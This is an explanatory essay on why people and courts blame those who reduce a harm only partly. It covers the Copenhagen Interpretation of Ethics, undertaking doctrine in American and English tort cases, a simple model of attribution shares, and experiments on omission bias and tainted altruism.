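# Blame and liability for interventions that only partly succeed

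## How acting on a problem can make someone answerable for it

People often blame whoever reduced a harm for the part that remains, and say little about those who never tried to reduce it. The blame may come as a lawsuit or just bad press, and the prospect of either can stop someone from taking a useful but imperfect safety measure.

In an invented example, quarry lorries use a country road where ten serious crashes happen at a blind bend in five years. A walking club puts up a convex mirror, and there are four crashes in the next five years. After the fourth, the local newspaper prints a photograph of the mirror covered in frost and asks why the club didn't fit a heated one. No reporter calls the farmer whose gate opens onto the bend, who watched the crashes for years and did nothing.

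The club is an *intervener*, meaning a person, company or public body that acts to reduce a harm. The mirror is a *partial mitigation*, a measure that lowers the expected harm without removing it. The four later crashes are the *residual harm*.

### The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics

*The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, a blog post by Jai Dhyani (2015), gave this pattern its best-known name. The name comes from a reading of quantum mechanics in which observing a particle settles its state. In the ethical version, anyone who observes or interacts with a problem becomes blameworthy for it, at the very least for not doing more, even if they made it slightly better. The post presents this as a description of how other people judge, and Dhyani does not share the view.

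One of Dhyani's examples is from the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2012. BBH Labs, part of an advertising agency, gave 13 homeless volunteers mobile WiFi hotspots and asked them to offer festival-goers a connection in exchange for donations. Each volunteer earned $20 a day plus the donations. Commentators called the scheme dystopian. Dhyani points out that nobody wrote editorials about the many firms that did nothing for Austin's homeless people that day.

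That may not be the whole explanation. One commenter on the post said that critics in such cases object to the damage they think the act does to a value they care about, rather than to incomplete help, as paying for blood might damage the altruism of donors. If that is right, critics would have objected however much BBH Labs paid.

Dhyani's other main example is New York City's 2010 test of its Homebase housing programme, in which the city tracked people it had kept out as a control group. The Manhattan borough president accused the city of "making guinea pigs" of vulnerable people. On Dhyani's account, the programme was already helping as many people as it could, and only the label "control group" was new. But The Real Deal's *City denies aid while testing housing program* (2010) reports that the city was refusing help for two years to people who were behind on rent and in danger of eviction.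 The total number helped may have been the same, but a tenant whom the city shut out for two years has a complaint that a tenant who merely missed a place does not. The anger was therefore not only about the city observing people it hadn't helped.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks "touching" a problem explains about half of our intuitions. In *More Drowning Children*, he imagines a cabin downstream of an enormous city, where a drowning child floats past every hour or so. Someone who has to live there for a few months saves one child a day and lets the rest go by. Years later, the same person sees a single child drowning in the river back home and walks on. On the Copenhagen view, the two refusals should be equally bad because the person touched both situations equally. Alexander expects most people to excuse the refusal to save a 37th child at the cabin but find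 the refusal at home unforgivable. He suggests that each further rescue brings the rescuer less pride and credit, so we understand why someone stops. If he is right, a history of helping can sometimes lead people to judge an intervener more leniently.

Alexander accepts both ideas as accounts of how people judge but rejects them as rules to live by. Someone who followed the Copenhagen rule would pay $525 to have the cabin moved out of earshot, even though the same money could cure a distant acquaintance of a rare disease. In another thought experiment, a householder by the river saves one child a day and offers to pay 80% of the cost of a lifeguard. The neighbour, who lives too far away to hear anything, refuses to pay the other 20% and calls the householder a monster for not doing more. It is hard to believe that the neighbour is the better person.

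### What a court needs before it orders anyone to pay

Courts, for the most part, do not reason like the neighbour. Tort law is the part of private law under which an injured person can claim a remedy, usually money, from whoever wronged them, and most tort cases are about *negligence*: harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The UBC Wiki, a reference site at the University of British Columbia, quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's version of the test, which has four parts:

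- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them.
- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than that.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss.
- **Causation.** The breach caused the loss, both in fact and closely enough for the law to count it.

A driver who crashed at the bend and sued the walking club would have to prove all four.

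A person who acts with good intentions can still breach a duty of care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, about a farmer who heard that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but increased it, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have done. American judges often apply that standard using the Hand formula, weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm (Posner 2003, in *Stockberger v. United States*).

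Under *strict liability*, someone who causes an injury is liable however careful they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a company that blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure people "full stop", whereas a driver, who is judged under negligence, has a duty not to injure them carelessly. Economists disagree about which rule leads to better spending on safety. Supporters of strict liability argue that a firm that pays for all its accidents will spend on prevention until a further pound saves less than a pound of harm, and will look for new ways to make its activity safer. Supporters of negligence answer that a firm will also take every precaution worth its cost if doing so frees it from liability.

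In either case, a person must first be someone who can be sued, and a bystander usually is not. Common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, generally do not require strangers to rescue each other. Posner gives the example of someone who sees a flowerpot falling towards another person's head and could save them with a shout. Staying silent would be reprehensible, but the victim's family could not sue. Some American states, including Vermont, have changed the rule. Posner lists several reasons for keeping it, including the difficulty of deciding who should pay when everyone on a crowded beach watches someone drown. Another is that people who feared liability would avoid places where they might have to attempt a rescue, which is much the same impulse as moving the cabin.

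Bystanders can still be blamed outside court. *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (2009), a legal blog post, describes what usually follows a notorious failure to help: the judge throws out the lawsuit, and commentators heap scorn on the bystanders if anyone can identify them. The farmer at the bend avoids this scorn partly because nobody has thought to ask about him.

English judges give similar protection to people who help badly. Leggatt and Burrows (2024) restated the rule for the UK Supreme Court in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, a case about police who left an icy road without warning signs. A defendant is generally liable only for making someone worse off than if the defendant had done nothing. They relied partly on a 1941 case in which a public board repaired a broken sea wall so inefficiently that the flooding lasted 178 days, instead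 of the 14 it would have lasted with competent work. The landowners lost because they would have suffered the same flooding without the board. But a fire brigade that switched off a working sprinkler system, and so let a building burn down, had to pay damages.

The walking club would probably pass this test unless a driver could show that he pulled out only because the frosted mirror seemed to show an empty road. The club could not defend itself against his claim by pointing to the six crashes that the mirror prevented, because the comparison is between his own position with the mirror and without it.

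### Outside interveners and risk sources

All of this protects an *outside intervener*, someone who did not create the risk. It gives much less protection to a *risk source*, a party whose own product or activity creates the risk it is trying to reduce. The walking club is an outside intervener. The quarry would have been a risk source if it had put up the same mirror, because its lorries are part of what makes the bend dangerous.

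In *Bell v. Grow With Me Childcare & Preschool LLC* (2018), the Nebraska Supreme Court drew on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement, a party whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, while a party whose conduct did not create the risk ordinarily owes none, even if it is well placed to help. The Restatement gives the example of a driver who fails to brake. Because the driver created the risk by driving, the failure counts as careless driving and not as a failure to rescue. A party that creates a risk therefore cannot escape its duty by doing nothing. Cloud seeders and passing rescuers typically did not create the risk they try to reduce, while an AI developer that adds safeguards to its own chatbot is closer to a party that did.

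### Three ways that acting adds responsibility

Acting on a problem can make the person who acts a visible cause of the harm that remains. Every crash at the bend has countless necessary conditions, including every failure to do something that would have prevented it. People looking for someone to blame tend to pick one condition, and the mirror is easier to notice than things nobody did. Psychologists have studied a related tendency, called omission bias, to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Being a visible cause probably damages a person's reputation more than their legal position, at least where judges compare the outcome with what would have happened if the defendant had done nothing.

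An act can also create a new duty. American lawyers call such an act an undertaking, and Posner (1983), in *Jackson v. City of Joliet*, gives the usual reason for the duty: other people are less likely to help once they see someone already helping. The parish council might have put up a warning sign if the club had not seemed to be dealing with the bend.

Finally, acting on a problem tends to *produce records that prove someone knew about it*. The club's minutes may say that the mirror frosts over every January. A claimant can use such a record to show that the danger was foreseeable and that a reasonable person would have done more.

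But knowledge alone does not create a duty, as the facts of *Bell* show. A nanny fatally injured a baby in 2013. Co-workers at two childcare centres where she had previously worked had seen her mistreat children and told their directors, who investigated but did not report her to the authorities. A jury awarded more than $5 million against the nanny, but the court dismissed the centres from the case. Their silence had not created or increased the danger she posed, and she no longer worked for them. The judges worried that the opposite rule would create "potentially limitless" liability for every citizen who saw possible abuse and failed to report it. Records are therefore most dangerous to a risk source, which already owes a duty and can dispute only whether it breached that duty. The same records may be embarrassing but legally harmless to an outside intervener.

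The remedies differ too. A legislature can remove a duty by statute, but it has little control over whose photograph the newspaper prints.

### A model of the decision

A short inequality describes the choice that an intervener faces. Let H be the expected harm if nobody acts. A measure costs c and removes a fraction m of the harm, leaving (1 − m)·H. The party also has an *attribution share*, the fraction of a harm that it expects others to charge to it, in damages or lost reputation. Call this share a0 if the party stays idle and a1 if it acts. A party that looks only at its own costs acts if

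a0·H > a1·(1 − m)·H + c

The left side is what someone loses by doing nothing, and the right side is what they lose by acting, which is a share of the remaining harm plus the cost of the measure.

The measure is worth taking for everyone combined whenever m·H is greater than c. A party that expected to bear the whole harm whether or not it acted (a0 = a1 = 1) would take the measure in exactly those cases, which matters for choosing between liability rules. If the two shares are equal but below 1, the party will skip some measures that are worth their cost, but never a free one.

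If a measure is free (c = 0), H cancels out, and the party is better off doing nothing when a1/a0 exceeds 1/(1 − m). This can happen only if a1 is larger than a0.

| Harm removed (m) | Idling is cheaper once a1/a0 exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 |

Weak measures are therefore the easiest to deter. If acting raises the blame per unit of remaining harm by a quarter, that is enough to deter a measure that removes a fifth of the harm. For a measure that removes nine-tenths, the blame would have to rise more than tenfold. A stranger who expects no blame for idling (a0 = 0) has a selfish reason to refuse any measure that leaves some harm and brings some blame for it.

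Suppose, purely for illustration, that H = 100, m = 60%, c = 5, a0 = 0.2 and a1 = 0.6. If the party does nothing, it bears 0.2 × 100 = 20 in blame. If it acts, it bears 0.6 × 40 = 24 in blame plus 5 for the measure, or 29 in total. The party is therefore better off doing nothing, even though spending 5 on the measure would reduce the harm by 60.

The party would instead act if the measure removed more than 75% of the harm, or if its share after acting fell below 0.375. The first condition is hard to meet for any safeguard that starts out crude and improves with use, because the crude version has to come first. The party would also act if it were a risk source and expected to bear half the harm even when it did nothing (a0 = 0.5, with a1 still at 0.6), because its expected cost would be 50 for doing nothing and 29 for acting. With these shares, the quarry would put up the mirror but the walking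 club would not.

Real walking clubs do sometimes put up mirrors, most likely because their members care about the people who crash, a motive the model leaves out. In *Altruism in Law and Economics*, Landes and Posner describe altruism as a possible cheap substitute for legal incentives to rescue, though they think it is fragile where rescue demands a lot of the rescuer. They also note that the law entitles doctors and rescuers at sea to payment in some cases. In the worked example, acting leaves the party 9 worse off and spares other people 60, so a party that gave their losses even a sixth of the weight of its own would act. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that acting triples the party's share of the blame. Experiments can test whether people really judge helpers that much more harshly than bystanders.

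## Experiments on blame for help that falls short

An experiment on the walking club's problem would be easy to design. One group would read about someone who ignores a danger, and another would read about someone who halves it. Both groups would then rate how much that person is to blame for the injuries that follow, and comparing their ratings would show whether a1 is larger than a0. None of the best-known experiments on blame makes quite this comparison, but a few come close enough to suggest an answer.

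### Causing harm and letting it happen

Omission bias has the most evidence behind it. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, paid 57 students to read stories, rate the characters' morality and justify the ratings in writing. In one story John, a club tennis player, is about to play Ivan Lendl in a final. He knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet when Lendl orders it himself. Lendl gets a stomach ache either way.

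Of the 57 students, 37 rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. When the researchers asked the students to imagine being jurors, 34 would have made John pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and 14 would have made him pay the same amount either way.

Each student had seen all the endings side by side, and some critics suspected that the effect depended on this. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore registered their predictions in advance and reran the experiment with 313 American online workers, each of whom read only one ending per story. Participants still rated the recommendation 0.45 standard deviations more immoral than the silence, and awarded Lendl 0.53 standard deviations more compensation for it. A second story, about an eyewitness who either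 lies to the police or tells them nothing, gave differences of 0.47 and 0.40. Participants also thought the characters who acted had intended the harm more, which may account for some of the extra blame.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). They found some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

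So the bias is probably real and moderate in size. But unlike John, who is trying to make Lendl ill, the walking club is not trying to harm anyone. Most of the crashes that remain at the bend would also have happened without the club.

That second difference seems to matter to people. In another experiment, Spranca and colleagues asked 27 participants to imagine a soldier who lets a radio message go astray to avoid a difficult mission. In one version the soldier is blocking the antenna and doesn't step aside, and in the other the antenna already points the wrong way and the soldier doesn't correct it. The soldier stays still in both, but 14 of the 27 thought blocking the antenna was worse, and nobody thought it was better. If the soldier had been somewhere else, the message would have got through in the first version but not in the second. The walking club has the same excuse as the soldier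 in the second version.

### The vaccine that kills fewer than the flu

Vaccination is a better comparison because the act does good overall. Ritov and Baron (2012), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, a reprint of their 1990 paper, describe people who are unwilling to vaccinate a hypothetical child when the vaccine itself can kill, even if it is much less likely to kill than the disease. In one of the experiments, described in Baron and Ritov (1994), *Reference points and omission bias*, a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but cause some deaths, and participants had to name the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child.

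Anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below that. The reluctant participants set an average limit of about 5 in 10,000, and some of them would not accept any risk from the vaccine.

A parent who stops at 5 counts a death from the vaccine about twice as heavily as a death from flu. In the model this is an a1/a0 of 2, enough to deter any free measure that removes less than half of the harm. However, these participants were making a decision, not judging someone else's, so the figure measures their reluctance to be responsible for a death and only indirectly the blame they would expect from others.

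The bias also depended on who would die. When the researchers told participants that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway, participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate. This suggests that people resist a measure that hurts somebody new much more than one that merely fails to save everybody. A mirror that frosts over mostly just fails to prevent some accidents, but it does new harm if a driver pulls out because of what he thought he saw in it and crashes.

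Baron and Ritov's own experiments, which varied whether an act led to the better or the worse of two possible outcomes, support the same conclusion. In one experiment, 62 students compared two investors who had ended up with the same money, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the alternative would have paid more, 42 of the students thought the investor who had kept the shares would feel better. When the alternative would have paid less, only 24 thought so, and 36 thought the one who had switched would feel better. That majority was not statistically significant, but across the experiments the penalty for acting shrank or reversed when the act led to the better outcome.

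A partial mitigation that works leads to the better outcome. Omission bias therefore gives little reason to expect extra blame for the walking club, as long as people know how many crashes there would have been without the mirror. The students were shown both outcomes, but a newspaper reader learns only about the frost and the crash.

### Good deeds that pay

People sometimes judge a good deed more harshly than one that does no good at all. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) describe one form of this, the tainted-altruism effect, which arises when the person doing good also gains from it.

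In the first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter and others that she worked at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale, they rated the man's morality 4.75 at the shelter and 5.62 at the coffee shop, a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. A third group, who read both versions, rated the two men about equally moral and thought the one at the shelter had done more good.

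The effect can cost charities money. In a second experiment, 93 participants chose between two fundraising promoters, one of whom raised more but took a larger cut. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 in proceeds before they would hire that promoter, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a corporation.

Newman and Cain think the explanation is whom people compare the person with. When someone gives to charity for selfish reasons, people compare them with a donor who would have given without expecting anything in return, which makes them look bad. People don't make that comparison when someone is merely selfish.

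They tested this on 145 adults with a story about a shop owner who wants more business and spends millions either on a charitable donation or on advertising. Among participants who read only the story, the donor scored 5.70 and the advertiser 6.34, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Other participants also read a brief reminder that the donor could have spent the money on advertising, or that the advertiser could have given it to charity. The reminder reversed the ranking, with the donor scoring 6.53 and the advertiser 5.49.

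The newspaper's question about a heated mirror may similarly make readers think of a better helper, while nothing makes them think of a better farmer. But the man at the coffee shop is not a bystander, and nobody in these stories suffers a harm that more help would have prevented. Participants punished a mixed motive. BBH Labs, as part of an advertising agency, was more exposed to that reaction than a walking club would be, and so is any company that makes its own product safer and hopes to sell more of it.

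The last of the four experiments is somewhat reassuring for companies. Newman and Cain asked 206 adults about the clothing company Gap, which gave half the profits from certain products to fight HIV/AIDS and malaria. Participants who also read that Gap kept the other half liked the company less than people who had read nothing about the campaign (5.16 against 5.74), but the two groups rated its morality almost the same (5.93 and 5.86). Adding that Gap did not have to give anything raised the morality score to 6.91.

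### Trials of two acceptable policies

The anger over New York's Homebase trial may instead reflect a dislike of experiments as such. In 2019 Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine domains. Their summary, quoted in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, is that people often approve of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapprove of randomly assigning the two to find out which is better.

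Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disagree. In their own research on companies, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. Objections to the conditions could still look like a dislike of experiments. Suppose half of a town objects to speed cameras and the other half to speed bumps. Half the town approves of each policy, but a trial of both upsets everyone, even if nobody minds trials. Dietvorst and colleagues also found a statistical problem in the 2019 paper they dispute. They tested seven of its nine scenarios with the problem corrected, and the aversion disappeared in all seven.

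Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the matter in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, and sided with the original claim. Meyer was one of them, so they were not neutral. Some people probably do object to experiments as such, but in fewer situations than the first paper suggested.

If people dislike a trial as much as its worst arm, the two-year refusal of help was enough to cause the anger at Homebase, whatever people thought about experiments. Neither side of the dispute compared the people running a trial with people who ignored the problem, which is the comparison that the Copenhagen Interpretation is about.

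### Cars that might have swerved

Blame for crashes involving automated cars is more closely tied to liability, because it usually falls on a company that can pay damages. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (2025), participants held the makers of automated vehicles responsible even for crashes the vehicles had not caused, because they imagined a better driver who would have avoided the collision.

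This resembles Newman and Cain's explanation, with a perfect driver in place of a pure donor. A car that crashes less often than people do is a partial mitigation, and its maker would like the public to compare it with the human driver it replaced. After a crash, people seem to compare it with something better than both. But a crash that someone else caused differs somewhat from a harm that a safety measure was meant to prevent and didn't, and people might be more or less forgiving of the latter.

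*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* reports how 396 participants divided the blame when a vehicle hit a pedestrian. If the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. This is partly because the company has taken over the driving, so there is no longer a human driver to blame. Participants also blamed the government more when the crash was severe.

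It is less clear whether people judge machines more harshly than humans who do the same thing. *Road rage against the machine* describes recent research as suggesting that they do. But in two studies in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, by about the same margin for humans and machines. In a third study, putting more blame on one party reduced the blame on the other, regardless of which was the machine. If these findings hold up, people would blame an automated safety measure more for seeming careless than for being automated.

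### A partial helper next to a bystander

The closest thing to a direct test is a small part of Spranca and colleagues' paper. Sam, a mechanic, sees a runaway train heading towards some workmen and can switch it to another track, where there are other men. Participants ranked four endings, and 32 gave usable answers. In one ending Sam leaves the train heading for three men, and in another he diverts it from three men towards two.

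Spranca and colleagues mention only four participants who did not rank the diversion above doing nothing. Two ranked them equally, and two ranked the diversion lower. The number is small even though Sam endangers two men who had been safe, whereas a mirror at a bend mostly does not endanger people who had been safe.

A medical version gave a similar result. An infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that removes this risk has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Imagining they were the physician, 48 participants rated each option on a scale from −100 to 100. Treatment averaged 53 and doing nothing averaged −38. Across this and two similar cases, in which they imagined being the patient or a public health official, participants preferred inaction, the more dangerous option, in 13% of comparisons. One participant explained that with treatment "the blame would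 be yours if brain damage occurred". The walking club might follow the same reasoning, but few participants shared it.

*It pays to be nice, but not really nice* (Klein, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier American findings that people judge selfish acts by how selfish they are, but pay less attention to how generous a generous act is. On that pattern, someone who gives too little should still be judged more favourably than a bystander who gives nothing.

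Many people's intuitions go the other way in one kind of case. Edward (2022) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Joe Horton in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. A passer-by can save one or both, and will break both arms in either case. It seems permissible to save neither, because the injury is so serious, but wrong to save only one, because saving the other would cause the passer-by no further harm. Edward doubts that saving just one is a genuine option for most people. Still, the case suggests that partial helpers are most likely to be condemned when they could have given the rest of the help without any further sacrifice. The newspaper's criticism would have been reasonable if a heated mirror had cost the same as an ordinary one.

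The train and infection experiments don't show that partial helpers escape blame. Participants in both saw the alternatives together, and Newman and Cain's effect disappeared under the same condition. People who read only about the helper might judge more harshly. A proper test would show each participant one story, in which the helper makes no profit and creates no new victims, and would vary how easily participants can think of a more complete remedy.

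Even that would not supply the numbers for the model. A half-standard-deviation difference in disapproval does not translate into a share of damages, and no experiment supports the assumption that acting triples a party's share. The closest available figure is the factor of two from the vaccine study, and it applies to deaths that the measure itself causes.

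## The legal duty that begins when help begins

In the vaccine study, people resisted a measure that caused new deaths far more than one that only failed to save everyone. Tort law treats volunteers much the same way. American judges do this partly through the doctrine of *undertaking*, which governs when starting to help creates a new duty of care. The doctrine gives some support to the belief that the law punishes good deeds, but it is much narrower than that belief suggests.

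### The parts of the rule

The usual starting point is section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which dates from the 1960s. As the Kansas Courts' *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream* sets it out, the section covers anyone who undertakes, for money or for nothing, to provide services that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. If they fail to take reasonable care and physical harm results, they are liable, but only if

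- the carelessness increased the risk of that harm, or
- the harm happened because the other person relied on the undertaking.

Section 324A covers harm to third parties, as when a shop hires an electrician and a badly fixed light falls on a customer. The wording in *Bjerke v. Johnson* also allows liability when the helper has taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim. A Minnesota court applied this rule to a security company that patrolled a parking garage under a contract with a hotel. The company had no explicit agreement with the garage's operator, but its patrols meant it had taken on the operator's duty to protect customers.

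Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* divides the California version into five elements. First, the helper must have undertaken to provide the service, which the Kansas Courts treat as a threshold requirement. A promise is not necessary. One opinion in *Bjerke v. Johnson* reviewed the case law and found no decision that required an explicit one. Second, the helper should have recognised that the service was necessary for somebody's protection, as is clearly the case with a mirror at a blind bend.

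The third element is carelessness, and the fourth is physical harm that results from it. A helper who took reasonable care is therefore not liable, however many crashes remain. The fifth element is the added risk, the reliance or the duty taken over from someone else. A careless helper also avoids liability if none of these three is present.

Much then depends on what "increases the risk" means. Suppose a well-placed mirror would have reduced crashes from ten to four, but the walking club hung it carelessly and there were seven. That is three more crashes than with competent help, but three fewer than with no help. Section 323 does not specify which comparison to make, but section 42 of the Third Restatement, which replaces it, compares the risk with what it would have been without the undertaking. Section 43 applies the same test to third parties. On that test the club is not liable unless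 somebody relied on the mirror.

Section 42 is also broader because it covers any service the helper knows or should know will reduce a risk of physical harm. That is close to a definition of partial mitigation.

Some courts also require less proof of causation than usual. In *Defensive AI*, an article arguing that overcautious medical chatbots fall under section 323, Gringras cites the 1978 Pennsylvania decision *Hamil v. Bashline*. On his reading, a claimant who relies on added risk has to show only that the careless help increased the danger, not that the harm would otherwise have been avoided.

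### Help that leaves someone worse off

A woman fell ill in the Gimbel Brothers department store in New York. According to her estate, staff put her in the store's infirmary and left her there for six hours without medical care, and she died. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros* (1935), the New York Supreme Court assumed that the store had owed her no duty and could have "let her be and die". But the court reasoned that if staff had left her on the shop floor, some bystander would surely have called an ambulance. Instead, the store had moved her to a place where no bystander could help and then done nothing itself.

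The judge was only deciding whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so nobody had yet proved that the staff neglected her. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros* (1936), the New York Appellate Division affirmed the decision without giving reasons. The original judge put the principle more broadly than the facts required, writing that anyone who takes on a task must do what an ordinary person would do in performing it. Taken alone, that principle would make every careless helper liable. The case is persuasive because somebody else would have called an ambulance if the staff had not stepped in.

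Help can also displace other help as people gradually get used to it. In the autumn of 1967 a six-year-old boy in Brooklyn, Darryle Davis, started first grade at a school one block from his home. For two weeks his mother walked with him and saw a crossing guard on Ralph Avenue every day. She then took a job and, trusting the guard, did not arrange for anyone else to walk with him. On 14 November the guard felt ill and told the police at 7.30 a.m. that she could not come. Police regulations required the precinct to send a patrolman, and required the patrolman to tell the school principal if more urgent work took him elsewhere. The police neither sent anyone nor told the principal. Shortly after 11.45 a taxi hit the boy, who suffered severe brain damage.

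In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), the New York Court of Appeals upheld a verdict against New York City after a car hit a boy at a school crossing where the police had not replaced an absent guard. If the police had never guarded the crossing, his mother would have had to find someone to walk with him, so he would have been in less danger that day. The court also stressed that the police had taken on a limited task for a limited group, children at particular crossings at particular times.

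The jury had assigned 75% of the liability to the city, the outside intervener, and 25% to the company that owned the taxi. Blame is rarely divided into numerical shares like this. The final damages were $625,000. A city that had never posted guards would probably have paid nothing, because New York cities are not generally liable for failing to provide police protection. But the jury held the city liable because the police did nothing about a missing guard that morning, not for accidents that happen while a guard is doing the job properly.

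The judges added that a city is not liable merely because its services are inadequate. If New York had proved that it had no officer to spare, a message to the principal would have been enough. The New York Appellate Digest's *City Had Assigned a Crossing Guard to the Crosswalk* describes a later case, in which a school bus hit a child at a crossing whose guard had called in sick that day. An appeal court found no "special relationship" between the city and the child's family, and said that the trial judge should have ended the case.

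A famous American case, *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), concerned a lighthouse on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi. On 1 October 1951 the tug *Navajo* ran aground there while the light was out, and sea water did $62,659.70 of damage to the fertiliser on the barge it was towing. The companies that sued blamed a loose connection that a proper inspection would have found. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government could be liable. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to rely on one, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working, and to repair it or warn ships if it failed.

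A lighthouse whose light has failed can be more dangerous than no lighthouse, because a captain who expects a light may take darkness to mean open water. The dissenting judges pointed out that navigators had been told this light was "unwatched", which would have given them a reason to rely on it less.

The defendants in all three cases could have met their duty with little effort and without removing the whole danger. The store could have called an ambulance, the police could have phoned the school, and the Coast Guard could have told ships that the light was out.

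### What the helper never took on

The Open Casebook's *H. R. Moch Company v. Rensselaer Water Company* describes a harder case. A water company had contracted to supply the city of Rensselaer, including its fire hydrants. A fire in one building spread to a warehouse and destroyed it. The warehouse's owner alleged that the company had known about the fire in good time and could have supplied enough water, but did not.

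The owner lost in 1928. According to LexPlug's summary, the company's failure was *nonfeasance*, a failure to act, which created no tort duty to members of the public. The contract did not help the owner either, because it was with the city. But Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion also contains the sentence that the judges in *Florence* quoted against New York City fifty years later: "The hand once set to a task may not always be withdrawn with impunity".

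The two cases do not obviously call for different outcomes, since a warehouse owner may well rely on hydrants when deciding whether to install a water tank. But Darryle's mother had watched the guard every day and changed her plans because of what she saw, whereas the owner complained that the company had withheld a benefit. Courts also worry more about a duty to everyone in a city than about a duty to the children at one crossing.

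A helper's duty also extends only as far as the help. Gringras cites *Bell v. Hutsell*, a 2011 Illinois case, for the rule that defendants are liable only for the particular services they chose to perform. The Hutsells had said they would not allow drinking at their son's party. Underage guests drank anyway, and two teenagers died in a car crash after leaving. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the claim that the parents had undertaken to prevent the drinking, because they had announced an intention to stop it but had not started to do so.

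The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same limit to a company called Carlisle. Workers at a depot argued that Carlisle should have given them comprehensive safety training. Carlisle had never undertaken to do so, and the court held that general warnings and manuals did not expand what it had undertaken. So a company that partly mitigates a risk by publishing one warning does not thereby promise every other protection.

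Offering aid and then leaving does not by itself create a legal duty. Severson, a law firm, describes a case in which paramedics attended a head-on collision and warned a driver that she might have injuries without symptoms. She repeatedly refused help, so they left, and she later had a stroke that the collision triggered. The paramedics owed her no duty because she had not alleged that they made her injury or her risk any worse.

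### The English version of the line

In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire* (1997), the Court of Appeal held an English fire brigade liable for switching off a working sprinkler system, because this did more harm than if the brigade had stayed away. The court rejected two other claims that it decided at the same time. In one, London firefighters arrived after small fires on waste land were already out and left without inspecting the neighbouring premises, where a fire later started. In the other, a chapel in West Yorkshire burned down because some hydrants did not work and firefighters could not find others in time.

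In the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), Lords Leggatt and Burrows endorsed this result. A fire brigade that ignores a call is not liable in negligence, so it would be illogical to make it liable for coming and failing. The judge in the 1997 case had imagined a drowning man whom a rescuer carelessly fails to save. The man would have drowned without the attempt, so his family should have no claim. The rule is stricter for a helper who makes things worse. The Hampshire brigade had to prove that the building would have burned down even if no firefighters had come, and it could not.

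Reassuring a caller by telephone can be enough to create a legal duty. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a doctor called an ambulance at 4.25 pm for a woman having an asthma attack. In two further calls, the ambulance service said that it would arrive within minutes. The ambulance arrived at 5.05, and because of the delay she stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. If she had known about the delay, someone would have driven her to hospital in time. The court held the ambulance service liable because it had accepted responsibility for her.

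By contrast, the police were not liable in *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015). A woman called them because her former partner had threatened to kill her. The police gave the call too low a priority, and he murdered her before they arrived. The call handler had promised only to pass the call to another force. An emergency service that wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to promise callers less, which may not be a bad thing if it prompts callers to look for other help.

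*Tindall* comes closest to a pure test of partial mitigation. At about 4.30 one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice on the A413. He had once worked as a road gritter and knew how dangerous the ice was, so he waved at passing traffic before telephoning the police. Three officers came, put out one "police slow" sign, swept up debris and asked for a gritter without explaining that it was urgent. Kendall left in an ambulance. At 5.26 the officers picked up their sign and drove back to the station. About twenty minutes later another car slid on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's head-on, killing both drivers.

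The judges called the officers' failure a "serious dereliction" of their duty to the public, but found that the officers had owed Tindall no duty of care. The sign had made the road safer for a while, and removing it returned the road to its earlier condition. A temporary or inadequate measure does not by itself create a duty to provide a better one.

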